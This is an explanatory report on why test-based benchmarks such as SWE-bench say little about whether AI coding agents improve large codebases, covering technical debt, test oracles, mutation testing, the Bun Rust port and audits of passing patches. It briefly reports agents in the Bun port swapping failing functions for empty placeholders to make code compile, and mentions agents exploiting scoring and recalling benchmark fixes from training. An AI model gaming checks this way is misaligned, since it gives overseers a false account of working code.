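# Why it is hard to judge whether an AI coding agent is improving a large codebase

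## What does it mean to improve a codebase, and how is an agent's work judged?

A codebase is the source code for a piece of software, together with its tests, configuration and build scripts. A coding agent is a language model that reads the codebase, edits files and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done. Researchers and companies mostly judge the result by running tests, which show whether the software behaves correctly now. The owners of a large codebase also care about how much work the next few hundred changes will take, and an agent can fix a bug in a way that adds to that work.

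The large codebases discussed here vary widely in size. Those in SWE-bench, the benchmark that set the standard for scoring agents, average 438,000 lines. The telephone switching system discussed at the end of this section had about 20 million lines in each release.

### From a task to a merged change

Developers keep a codebase in a repository, which stores the current files and a record of every past change, so anyone can see who changed a line and when, or go back to an earlier version. To change the code, a developer edits a copy and opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that maintainers review before merging it into the main code. The repository usually also holds a test suite, a set of small programs that each run part of the software and check the result against an expected one. Continuous integration automatically builds the software and runs the suite whenever someone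 proposes or merges a change. Its main use is to catch regressions, which are behaviours that worked before a change but not after it.

Suppose a user files an issue (a written bug report or feature request) because a program rejects 29 February as a date. An agent given this issue searches the repository for the code that parses dates, reads it and some of the files that call it, and perhaps writes a short script to reproduce the error. It edits the parser, runs the tests, reads any failure messages and edits again. Its final output is a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes current agents as able to do all of this, from finding the relevant code to checking the change by running it.

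### The standard scoring procedure

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual way to score such a patch. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying its other changes, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The developers' solutions are typically small relative to the codebase, editing an average of 1.7 files and 32.8 lines in repositories with about 3,000 non-test files.

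For each task, scoring goes as follows.

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the starting state, which is the repository as it stood just before the developers fixed the problem.
2. The agent produces a patch. It does not see the tests that the developers added with their own fix.
3. A script applies the patch to the starting state and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem in the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check for regressions.
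4. The task counts as resolved if the patch applies and every test in both groups passes. One failure in either group means the task is unresolved.

The resolve rate is the share of tasks the agent resolves. In the 29 February case, a fail-to-pass test might check that the parser returns a valid result for that date in a leap year, while the pass-to-pass tests check the ordinary dates it already handled. In SWE-bench, the median task has 51 tests that check earlier behaviour still works, and 40% of tasks have at least two fail-to-pass tests.

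In 2023, models wrote patches from files that a separate search step had picked out for them, and the best model resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Agents have changed greatly since then, but the scoring rule is the same. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), a survey, still defines success as a patch that applies and passes every test in both groups. Researchers have mostly worked on the quality and range of the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, human software engineers removed tasks with underspecified issues or overly restrictive tests, according to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists other successors that extend the tasks to more programming languages, issues with images and building new features.

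The procedure has real strengths. It is cheap to repeat, it leaves no room for a judge's taste, and it allows any solution that behaves correctly, including one quite unlike the developers' own. But the structure of the patch has no place in the score. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, point out that an agent that hard-codes a brittle fix and an agent that writes clean, extensible code may pass the same test suite, and that the difference becomes visible only when the code has to change again. Under the standard procedure it never does have to change again. The script records a pass or a fail, the evaluators discard the patched repository, and the next task starts from code that the developers wrote. (Tests also leave a good deal of present behaviour unchecked, which is a separate problem.)

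### Improvement as present behaviour and future cost

A change improves a codebase if what it adds to the software's present behaviour is worth more than what it adds to the expected cost of future changes. In symbols, let B be the worth of the present behaviour and F the expected cost of the changes still to come, both in hours of work:

improvement = (rise in B) − (rise in F)

F = sum over possible future changes c and the people or agents w who might make them of p(c, w) × k(c, w)

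Here p(c, w) is the chance that change c comes along and that w makes it, and k(c, w) is the hours it would then take, including time spent repairing whatever it breaks. On this definition, a change that tidies the code without altering its behaviour can be an improvement, since it lowers F, and a bug fix can be a loss. When two patches produce the same behaviour, B is the same for both, so they differ only in the hours each takes to write and the F each leaves behind.

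A developer or agent can implement a feature properly or take a shortcut, such as copying a block of code instead of moving it into a shared function. Suppose the shortcut saves 2 hours now but adds 10 minutes to each of 50 later changes, because whoever makes them has to find and edit both copies. It then adds more than 8 hours of work in total, leaving the project over 6 hours worse off. Both versions pass the same tests, which don't measure the time saved or added.

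Nobody can determine F from the code alone, because it depends on how many changes come later and who makes them. In the same example, the shortcut breaks even at 12 later changes. If the team drops the feature after 5, it has lost 50 minutes and saved 2 hours, so the shortcut was the right decision. A developer who remembers the second copy might lose 2 minutes per change instead of 10, in which case all 50 changes take an extra 100 minutes and the shortcut still saves time. If another agent makes the next change, the figure could be different again, because there is no obvious reason why code that slows down a person should slow down an agent by the same amount.

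This happens in real systems too. The designers of telephone switching software assumed that a subscriber's phone stays in one place, which was reasonable until mobile phones arrived and the software had to handle phones that roam between cell sites. The assumption caused no trouble until changes conflicted with it, and then it caused a lot. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) uses this case to show how a change can violate a system's original design. The paper also notes that the difficulty of a change depends on the developer who makes it, that nobody has devised a definitive adjustment for developer ability, and that its own models mostly have to treat differences in ability as noise.

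### Maintainability, architecture and technical debt

Maintainability, as the property that keeps F low is usually called, is how easily and safely people can understand, correct and extend code later. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010, which Chen and colleagues take as their starting point, defines it by how effectively people can modify software without adding defects or making its existing quality worse. Those modifications have not happened yet, so any measurement of the current code can only be a proxy, and evidence is needed to show how good a proxy it is.

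Much of a large system's maintainability comes from its architecture, which is how the system is divided into parts and the rules for which parts may depend on which. If the division is good, someone can change how invoices are printed without reading the code that stores customer records. A patch can work and still break one of these rules with a single line that uses another part's internals. The problem appears later, when somebody changes those internals without knowing that code outside the part relies on them.

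The term "technical debt" goes back to Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on software for managing portfolios of short-term securities. His team released early versions quickly and then rewrote the mature sections, many of them several times, which he called consolidation. He warned against skipping this step, writing, "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds up development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on the not-quite-right code counts as interest, and enough unconsolidated code can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Yet he wrote that immature code may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer, so it could pass any test the customer would think of.

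The term "technical debt" is now used more broadly. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that debt is not limited to first-time code and that there are many reasons to take it on, not all of them bad. For coding agents, Pan and colleagues define it as the burden that a change meeting an immediate requirement can place on future work, which is close to a rise in F. Unlike someone who borrows from a bank, a programmer who takes a shortcut doesn't know the principal or the interest rate in advance, because both depend on changes that nobody has asked for yet.

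### Continuing change and code decay

F matters mainly because software changes after release. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, argued that software in use has to change. A program that serves some human activity must follow that activity as it changes, and introducing the program changes the activity further, because people who get a new tool start wanting new things from it. Lehman's law of continuing change holds that such a program must keep changing or become steadily less useful. His law of increasing complexity adds that a program's structure deteriorates as people change it, unless they work to maintain or reduce its complexity. A resolve rate is the kind of visible short-term benefit that Lehman thought managers pursue while neglecting this work. Colyer (2020), in a summary of the paper, quotes him on managers who seek "maximum local payoff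 with visible short-term benefit" and leave out long-term penalties that they can neither predict precisely nor put a cost on.

Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, reviewed some forty years of research on Lehman's laws. Lehman had based the first version, in 1974, on a single system, IBM's OS/360 operating system. Later studies of open-source software all confirmed the law of continuing change, but most contradicted the law of increasing complexity, and the reviewers conclude that later changes do not seem to get harder. This evidence is rather indirect, because many of the studies tracked only the size of the code and took accelerating growth as a sign that complexity was not holding the project back. A project can also speed up because more people join it. The law of increasing complexity is also hard to refute, since a project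 whose complexity stays flat may have done the work that Lehman said could prevent an increase. Still, Chen and colleagues overstate the evidence when they cite Lehman's laws as revealing that quality inherently degrades. It is safer to conclude that quality commonly tends to decline and that work can hold off the decline.

Eick and colleagues looked for the decline directly in the change records of the telephone switching system. The system was fifteen years old, more than 10,000 developers had worked on it, and its history recorded every edit. They called code decayed if it is "harder to change than it should be", judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. By this definition, correct code can still be decayed. Code can also gain value while it decays, because the changes that add features also cause the decay.

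Their analysis covered one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files, with some 130,000 recorded edits. In well-divided code most changes stay local, and the clearest result was that changes became less local over time. Fewer than 2% of changes touched more than one file in 1989, but more than 5% did by 1996, a trend that no single change would have revealed.

They also mapped which modules developers tended to change together. In 1988 the map showed two clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26, and the distance between them was 6.4 times their typical spread. A year later the ratio had dropped to 3.8, and by the end of 1996 the clusters were no longer visible. Parts that the designers had meant to be independent had become dependent on each other, possibly because of unforeseen new features.

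A module's history of large, recent changes best predicted where faults would appear over a two-year period, with the weight of a past change falling by roughly half each year. Once the model included that history, adding the module's size or standard measures of its complexity did not improve the predictions. Effort is the closest thing in the study to F, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Records of hours existed for only 54 features. Changes that touched more files tended to take more work, but the model explained only 38% of the variation, and the researchers call the result suggestive rather than definitive.

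They caution that some of the wider spread of changes, and some of the lost separation between modules, could simply reflect the subsystem's growth, and they found no dramatic, widespread decay. After fifteen years the developers could still add new features, although nearly all of them agreed that the work was getting harder.

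## Why do passing tests say so little about a large codebase?

A passing test shows that the program, run once on one input, gave the result someone had specified as correct. A large codebase allows far more runs than anyone can try, and for many of them nobody has decided what the correct result would be. Every test can therefore pass while some of the software's current behaviour is wrong. Passing tests also don't show whether a change makes future work harder or easier.

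### The oracle problem

Every test pairs an input with some way of deciding whether the output is right, which researchers call a test oracle. For the date parser, the oracle might be an assertion that 29 February 2024 is a valid date, which is easy to confirm with a calendar. Most oracles are harder to obtain. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. The survey treats an oracle as a partial function, which gives a verdict of true or false for some of what testers observe and no verdict for the rest.

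The verdict on whether a program's output is correct can come from a formal specification, from another artefact such as an earlier version of the program, or from a person reading the output. Crashes are easy to judge, since almost no program should crash. Software can generate millions of test inputs, but unless the program crashes, each output still needs a verdict.

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct) or if checking its output is too difficult in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer they didn't have, and others because they produce more output than anyone will read. Large codebases contain plenty of code like this. For example, nobody can write down the one right order for a page of search results, so testers check simple cases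 with known answers and look for results that seem implausible.

An experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives some idea of how much a missing oracle matters. Its researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched code for 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026). A bug counted as found only if the model submitted an input on which the patched and unpatched versions behaved differently. With the code alone, the model found 11 of the bugs. When also given the rule the code was meant to obey, it found 20. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, found none without the rule and one with it. Part of the gain probably comes from a narrower search, because the rule also helps show where to look. Even so, the code was the same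 both times, and the model had at first lacked a statement of what the code should do.

### What size adds

Large programs have many options, including command-line flags, configuration settings and feature switches. Thirty independent on/off options give 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, configurations. A suite of 20,000 tests, each run in a different configuration, would reach about 0.0019% of them, with one test in each.

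Most configuration bugs depend on only a few options, so that figure overstates the problem. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that failures in the systems it examined involved at most six conditions. Thirty options form 435 pairs with four possible settings each, and eight well-chosen configurations can cover all 1,740 settings. But a suite that mostly runs with the default options gets little of this benefit, however many tests it has, and each extra configuration still needs an oracle.

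Old systems also meet requirements that nobody recorded. Suppose a billing program rounds certain prices down because one customer's accounting system once rejected anything else. The developer who added the rule has left, and no test covers it. If an agent removes the odd-looking rule, it breaks the requirement, but the test suite still passes. A new employee could make the same mistake, though a colleague might remember why the rule exists.

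Users add requirements of their own. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, regardless of what is documented. Winters, Manshreck and Wright (2020), in *Software Engineering at Google*, give the example of a hash table, a data structure whose entries have no guaranteed order. Programs come to rely on the order anyway, and break when it changes.

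Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had a similar problem. Version 1.4.0 raised an error when code converted an array to text and the array contained itself. The JavaScript standard has historically left this case undefined, and earlier versions of Bun had treated the inner reference as empty. The change broke a renderer in the graphics library three.js, according to the notes for Bun 1.4.1, which restored the old behaviour. A test suite that checks only promised behaviour would miss this kind of breakage.

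Some tests, which developers call flaky, also pass and fail at random on the same code, often because they don't wait properly for a slow operation to finish. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that almost 16% of Google's tests had some flakiness and that 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Even if each of 20,000 tests fails falsely only once in 10,000 runs, a correct program passes the whole suite only about 13.5% of the time. Teams respond by rerunning failed tests and accepting a later pass, which also lets through real bugs that appear only occasionally, such as two threads writing to the same memory.

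Assertions mostly compare values, so they rarely cover speed or structure. A team can put a time limit on an operation, but timings vary between machines, so the limit has to be loose. If 50 merged changes each slow the operation by 1%, it ends up 64% slower, and no single change looks alarming. Teams can also test structure with tools such as ArchUnit, a Java library that turns a rule like "invoicing must not depend on customer storage" into a test, but somebody has to state the rule first. In the telephone switching subsystem that Eick and colleagues studied, separate clusters of modules merged over eight years. Tests that compare outputs could not have detected that developers now had to edit files from different clusters together.

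### Coverage and fault detection

Teams often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Coverage is useful for finding code that no test reaches. It says nothing about whether a test checks the result, as this example shows:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 != 0:
        return False
    if year % 100 == 0 and year % 400 != 0:
        return False
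    return True

def test_is_leap():
    is_leap(2023)
    is_leap(1900)
    is_leap(2024)
```

The three calls run every line of `is_leap` and take both branches of each `if`, so a coverage tool reports 100%. But the test asserts nothing, so it can fail only if the function crashes, and it would pass even if the function returned `False` for every year.

Coverage with real assertions is a better guide, but still a weak one. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites for five Java systems by drawing tests at random from each system's own suite. They planted small faults in the code and compared each suite's coverage with the share of faults it caught. Bigger suites tend to cover more and catch more, so they compared suites with the same number of tests. Among these, the correlation between coverage and fault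 detection was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better. Nine of the 21 bugs in Anthropic's experiment came from SQLite, a database whose developers report covering every branch of its core library, though some of those bugs may lie outside the core.

### Mutation testing

Planting faults to find out how many a suite catches is called mutation testing. It goes as follows.

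1. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as `and` replaced by `or`. Each altered copy is a mutant.
2. The tool runs the test suite on every mutant.
3. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived.
4. Developers exclude equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input. Replacing `year % 4 != 0` with `year % 4 > 0` creates one, because this remainder is never negative in Python.
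5. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants.

The table covers five mutations of `is_leap`, each run against three versions of the test: the empty one above, one with correct assertions for the same three years, and one that also has an assertion for 2000.

| Mutation | No assertions | 2023, 1900, 2024 | 2000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First `return False` becomes `return True` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
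| `and` becomes `or` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| `year % 400 != 0` becomes `year % 400 == 0` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| `return True` becomes `return False` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| `and year % 400 != 0` disappears | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| **Mutation score** | **0%** | **80%** | **100%** |

Coverage is 100% in all three columns. The developer can also see from the surviving mutant that the suite needs a test for a century year that is a leap year.

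Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time on a large codebase. For a repository of 438,000 lines, the SWE-bench average, with one mutant for every ten lines and a ten-minute test suite, running the full suite on every mutant would take 7,300 hours. Tools reduce this by running only the tests that reach the altered line. Researchers also disagree about how well mutants stand in for real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults and found that common mutations were good stand-ins for 73% of them. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found only weak correlations between the two after accounting for the size of the test suite.

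A high mutation score also doesn't solve the oracle problem. If a developer runs the program and copies its outputs into assertions, the resulting tests can kill every mutant, because any change in behaviour makes them fail, including a fix to an existing bug.

### Tests that agents write themselves

This limitation matters for coding agents because they often write the code and its tests from the same interpretation of the task. Suppose an agent works from the mistaken assumption that no century year is a leap year. It leaves out the 400-year rule and writes a test asserting that 2000 is not a leap year, and the test passes. More tests from the same agent might not catch the mistake.

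*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that each of six models on SWE-bench Verified wrote tests about as often on tasks it resolved as on tasks it failed. The tests more often printed values for the agent to read than asserted what the values should be. Changing the prompts of four agents to make them write more or fewer tests did not significantly change their results. So agents use these tests mainly to observe the program, and the tests may be of little use to the next person who changes it.

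Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked at commits (recorded changes to a repository) from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. A mock stands in for another part of the system and returns a fixed answer. It makes a test fast and reliable, but the test still passes if the real part starts returning something else. The study doesn't measure how many faults the tests miss.

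Agents can write stronger tests when they are given specific faults to catch. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025) had a language model create mutants that represented privacy faults and then write tests to detect them. Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tests. But people chose which kind of fault to look for, and so supplied some of the knowledge that an oracle needs.

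### An older program as the oracle

Tests work best when a trusted program already does what the new one should do. Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and examines every difference in behaviour, so nobody has to work out the right output in advance. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) tested C compilers this way on randomly generated programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs with the same approach over three years. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

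When two programs produce different outputs, someone still has to decide which is right. Even matching outputs can be wrong, because both programs can share a mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this with 27 programs that different people had written independently from one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Translating a program into another language avoids much of this difficulty, since the goal is to match the old behaviour.

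### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a JavaScript runtime with a built-in package manager, bundler and test runner. Until 2026, much of Bun was written in Zig, where programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent.

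Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and exercise the program from outside, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about coding agents, credits the suite with making the port possible, because it could serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any implementation has to pass.

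Agents first translated the 1,448 Zig files one by one, following a written guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Two other Claude instances reviewed each piece of work, with instructions to find faults. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compile without doing the original work. He changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full test run. By the end, every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted, and Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running.

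This is good evidence that the port preserved most of the behaviour its users see. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The database company Prisma describes a test closer to strict differential testing, which ran the same script on both versions. Memory use passed 900 MiB on the Zig version after about 96 rounds, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB on the Rust version over 4,096 rounds. This difference was an improvement. One of Bun's own tests at first counted a similar improvement as a failure. It required an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory and could read the file.

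By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an assertion runs the code inside it in every build. The agents used a Rust assertion that is removed from release builds, and one of these contained a function call that did necessary work. As a result, a web development feature worked in debug builds but broke for users. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 in the code that stores long file names. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. Only a test with an unusually large project would have caught this.

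Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argues that the tests could not justify merging a million lines of new code. Kelley created Zig, and his relationship with Bun had broken down by then. He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the test suite was good enough to catch everything. He has a point, since Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, so the suite had missed at least that many. But the port only had to match the old program, and a suite that misses a slow memory leak can still catch a badly translated parser. Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed. Humans did not review all of it, but Sumner read a lot of it himself, and it also had automated review.

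The first stable Rust release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, and included many new features. Bun's notes for the next version list fixes for at least 15 regressions from that release, such as network requests that timed out too early, but don't say which came from the port and which from the new features. That next version introduced a fault that stopped programs using the Elysia web framework from loading, according to the notes for the release after it. Bun also uses a second, external check, the tests of Node.js, the runtime it aims to replace. According to Bun (2026), version 1.4 passes 403 of 415 tests for Node's web server module but only 22 of 110 for its debugging interface.

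None of these tests measure how easy the new code is to change. Sumner says it feels very similar to the old code, and that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the translation. That is plausible for a line-by-line port, but such a port also keeps the old design. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler's memory checks don't fully apply, and Sumner expects to reduce this gradually. A commenter in a forum thread on Kelley's essay, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, describes the result as deeper technical debt, because the team still has to do the work of turning it into ordinary Rust. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complains of missed release dates and counts 15,800 commits from Bun's bot in one month, against 790 from Sumner. At that rate people can read only a small part of the new code, so the project depends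 even more on its tests.

Some readers thought the port less impressive because the agents had an oracle. The software developer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks this underrates it, since agents can produce and refine very complex software if someone builds a good way of verifying it. The approach seems to work well for other translations too. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes a new type checker, ported from Microsoft's own, that passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. Good verification is hard to build for other kinds of work, because most requested changes to a large codebase involve behaviour that no existing program has.

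### Building a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes a project that had excellent tests but no old code to translate. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build a working Linux kernel.

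The kernel was difficult because it is effectively one enormous test. When it failed, every agent found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle. His script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If that kernel worked, the files from the new compiler were probably fine. If it didn't, the script switched some of those files to GCC and tried again, to narrow down which ones were compiled incorrectly. If half of them switch each time, 12 rounds are enough to find one bad file among 4,000. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files both came from the new compiler, so the agents had to search for pairs as well.

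These tests showed that the compiler translated a great deal of real C correctly, but they did not require its output to be efficient or compact. Even with every optimisation switched on, its output ran less efficiently than GCC's with every optimisation off. One stage of starting Linux on x86 processors needs code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took more than 60, so it calls GCC for that stage, and a test that checks only whether Linux starts would still pass.

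Opinions of the code itself are mixed but not bad. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini calls its quality reasonable but nowhere near that of an expert Rust programmer. He had assigned one agent just to merge duplicated code.

He also found the compiler increasingly hard to extend. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so he added continuous integration with stricter checks to block these changes. He still could not remove several of the limitations, and new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. The pass rate can't show whether the remaining problems were simply the hardest or whether the structure of the code had made them harder.

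## How much work that passes a benchmark is correct and acceptable to maintainers?

Studies of SWE-bench Verified suggest that 10–20% of passing patches are wrong, and that maintainers would reject about half of all passing patches. The resolve rate can also be too low, because some tests fail correct patches, and it can be meaningless when an agent passes by exploiting the scoring. Most of these figures come from small, single changes and from models that newer ones have replaced.

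### Wrong patches that pass

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) measured how often wrong patches pass the scoring tests. The study covered all 877 passing patches that three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The agents' resolve rates were between 53% and 62%.

Part of the problem is that the scoring script runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so the pass-to-pass tests leave out the rest of the repository's suite. When Wang and colleagues ran every test file, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passed. One task, in the web framework Django, involved encoding session data in an older format. An agent's patch passed the scoring tests but failed a test in another file, apparently because its output was incompatible with Django's existing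 function for decoding that format.

The researchers used differential testing to find mistakes that the full test suite also missed. Their tool, PatchDiff, treats the developers' fix as the trusted program.

1. It runs the repository's tests and records the chain of function calls, looking for functions that the tests call directly and that lead to code changed by either patch. It keeps up to ten of these functions, preferring those closest to the change.
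2. For each function, it gives a language model both patches, the surrounding code and an example of how a test reaches the changed code. The model has to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It gets ten attempts, plus up to two rounds of repairs for tests that fail with both patches.
3. To screen out flaky tests, it runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

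PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%), and the full developer suite had missed 215 of these. A difference isn't always a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions. For example, in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted imaginary coordinates. Of the other 11 patches, six fixed the issue for only some inputs, three made unnecessary changes that altered other behaviour, and two contained coding errors.

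Agents more often did too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from something only the agent had added, and in 4 it came from something the agent had left out. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

The undecided patches are an example of the oracle problem. In one task, matplotlib, a plotting library, could not save certain figures because one component, the canvas, cannot be written to a file. With the agent's patch, the figure loaded without a canvas, while the developers' version kept the canvas available after loading. The issue didn't specify whether a loaded figure should have one.

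The researchers assumed that the share of wrong patches in their sample held for all 260, which gives about 74 wrong patches. They added 23 that had failed the full suite but that PatchDiff had not picked out, for a total of about 97 of 877, or 11%. Removing these would lower the agents' resolve rates by about 6 percentage points on average. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct; if all of them were wrong, it would be about 31%. Both methods probably missed some wrong patches too, since PatchDiff relied on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

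Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher rate by looking for weak points in the tests. They had a language model write tests for relevant lines that the existing tests never reached. The model then wrote wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place, so weak tests can distort agents' rankings as well as their scores.

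The 20% may include some acceptable patches. The model could see the developers' fix when it wrote the tests, so a test could require an arbitrary detail of that fix. According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu's team inspected all 500 tasks and found new tests with this kind of problem in 53 of them. The team revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

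People can still disagree about whether a patch is wrong. In one Django task, the developers' patch converted the database password to text before passing it on, but 25 agent patches did not. Those patches work for ordinary passwords but fail if someone has set the password as a number. They are wrong only if numeric passwords were supposed to work.

Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose reference solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. They could strengthen the tests there about as often.

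### Sound patches that fail

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to reduce this problem. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. It presented these as a more reliable measure in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), but its later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found that many flawed tasks remained.

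The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that a correct solution need not share. One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails.
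- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was missing from the task description. For example, SymPy's developers had fixed three issues in one pull request. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so these shares don't hold for the whole benchmark. They do give a minimum for the whole benchmark, because 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The audit was also much more likely to find tests that reject correct patches than tests that accept wrong ones, because o3 probably passed tasks with very lenient tests consistently, which would have kept them out of the sample.

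If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Models can sometimes pass such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and approximately the right Django version for it.

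The likely explanation is that the repositories are public, so a model may have seen the developers' fixes during training. To test this, OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details of the tasks, and each could reproduce the developers' fix or the exact task description for at least some of them. Differences between the top scores may therefore be due to memorization as much as coding skill.

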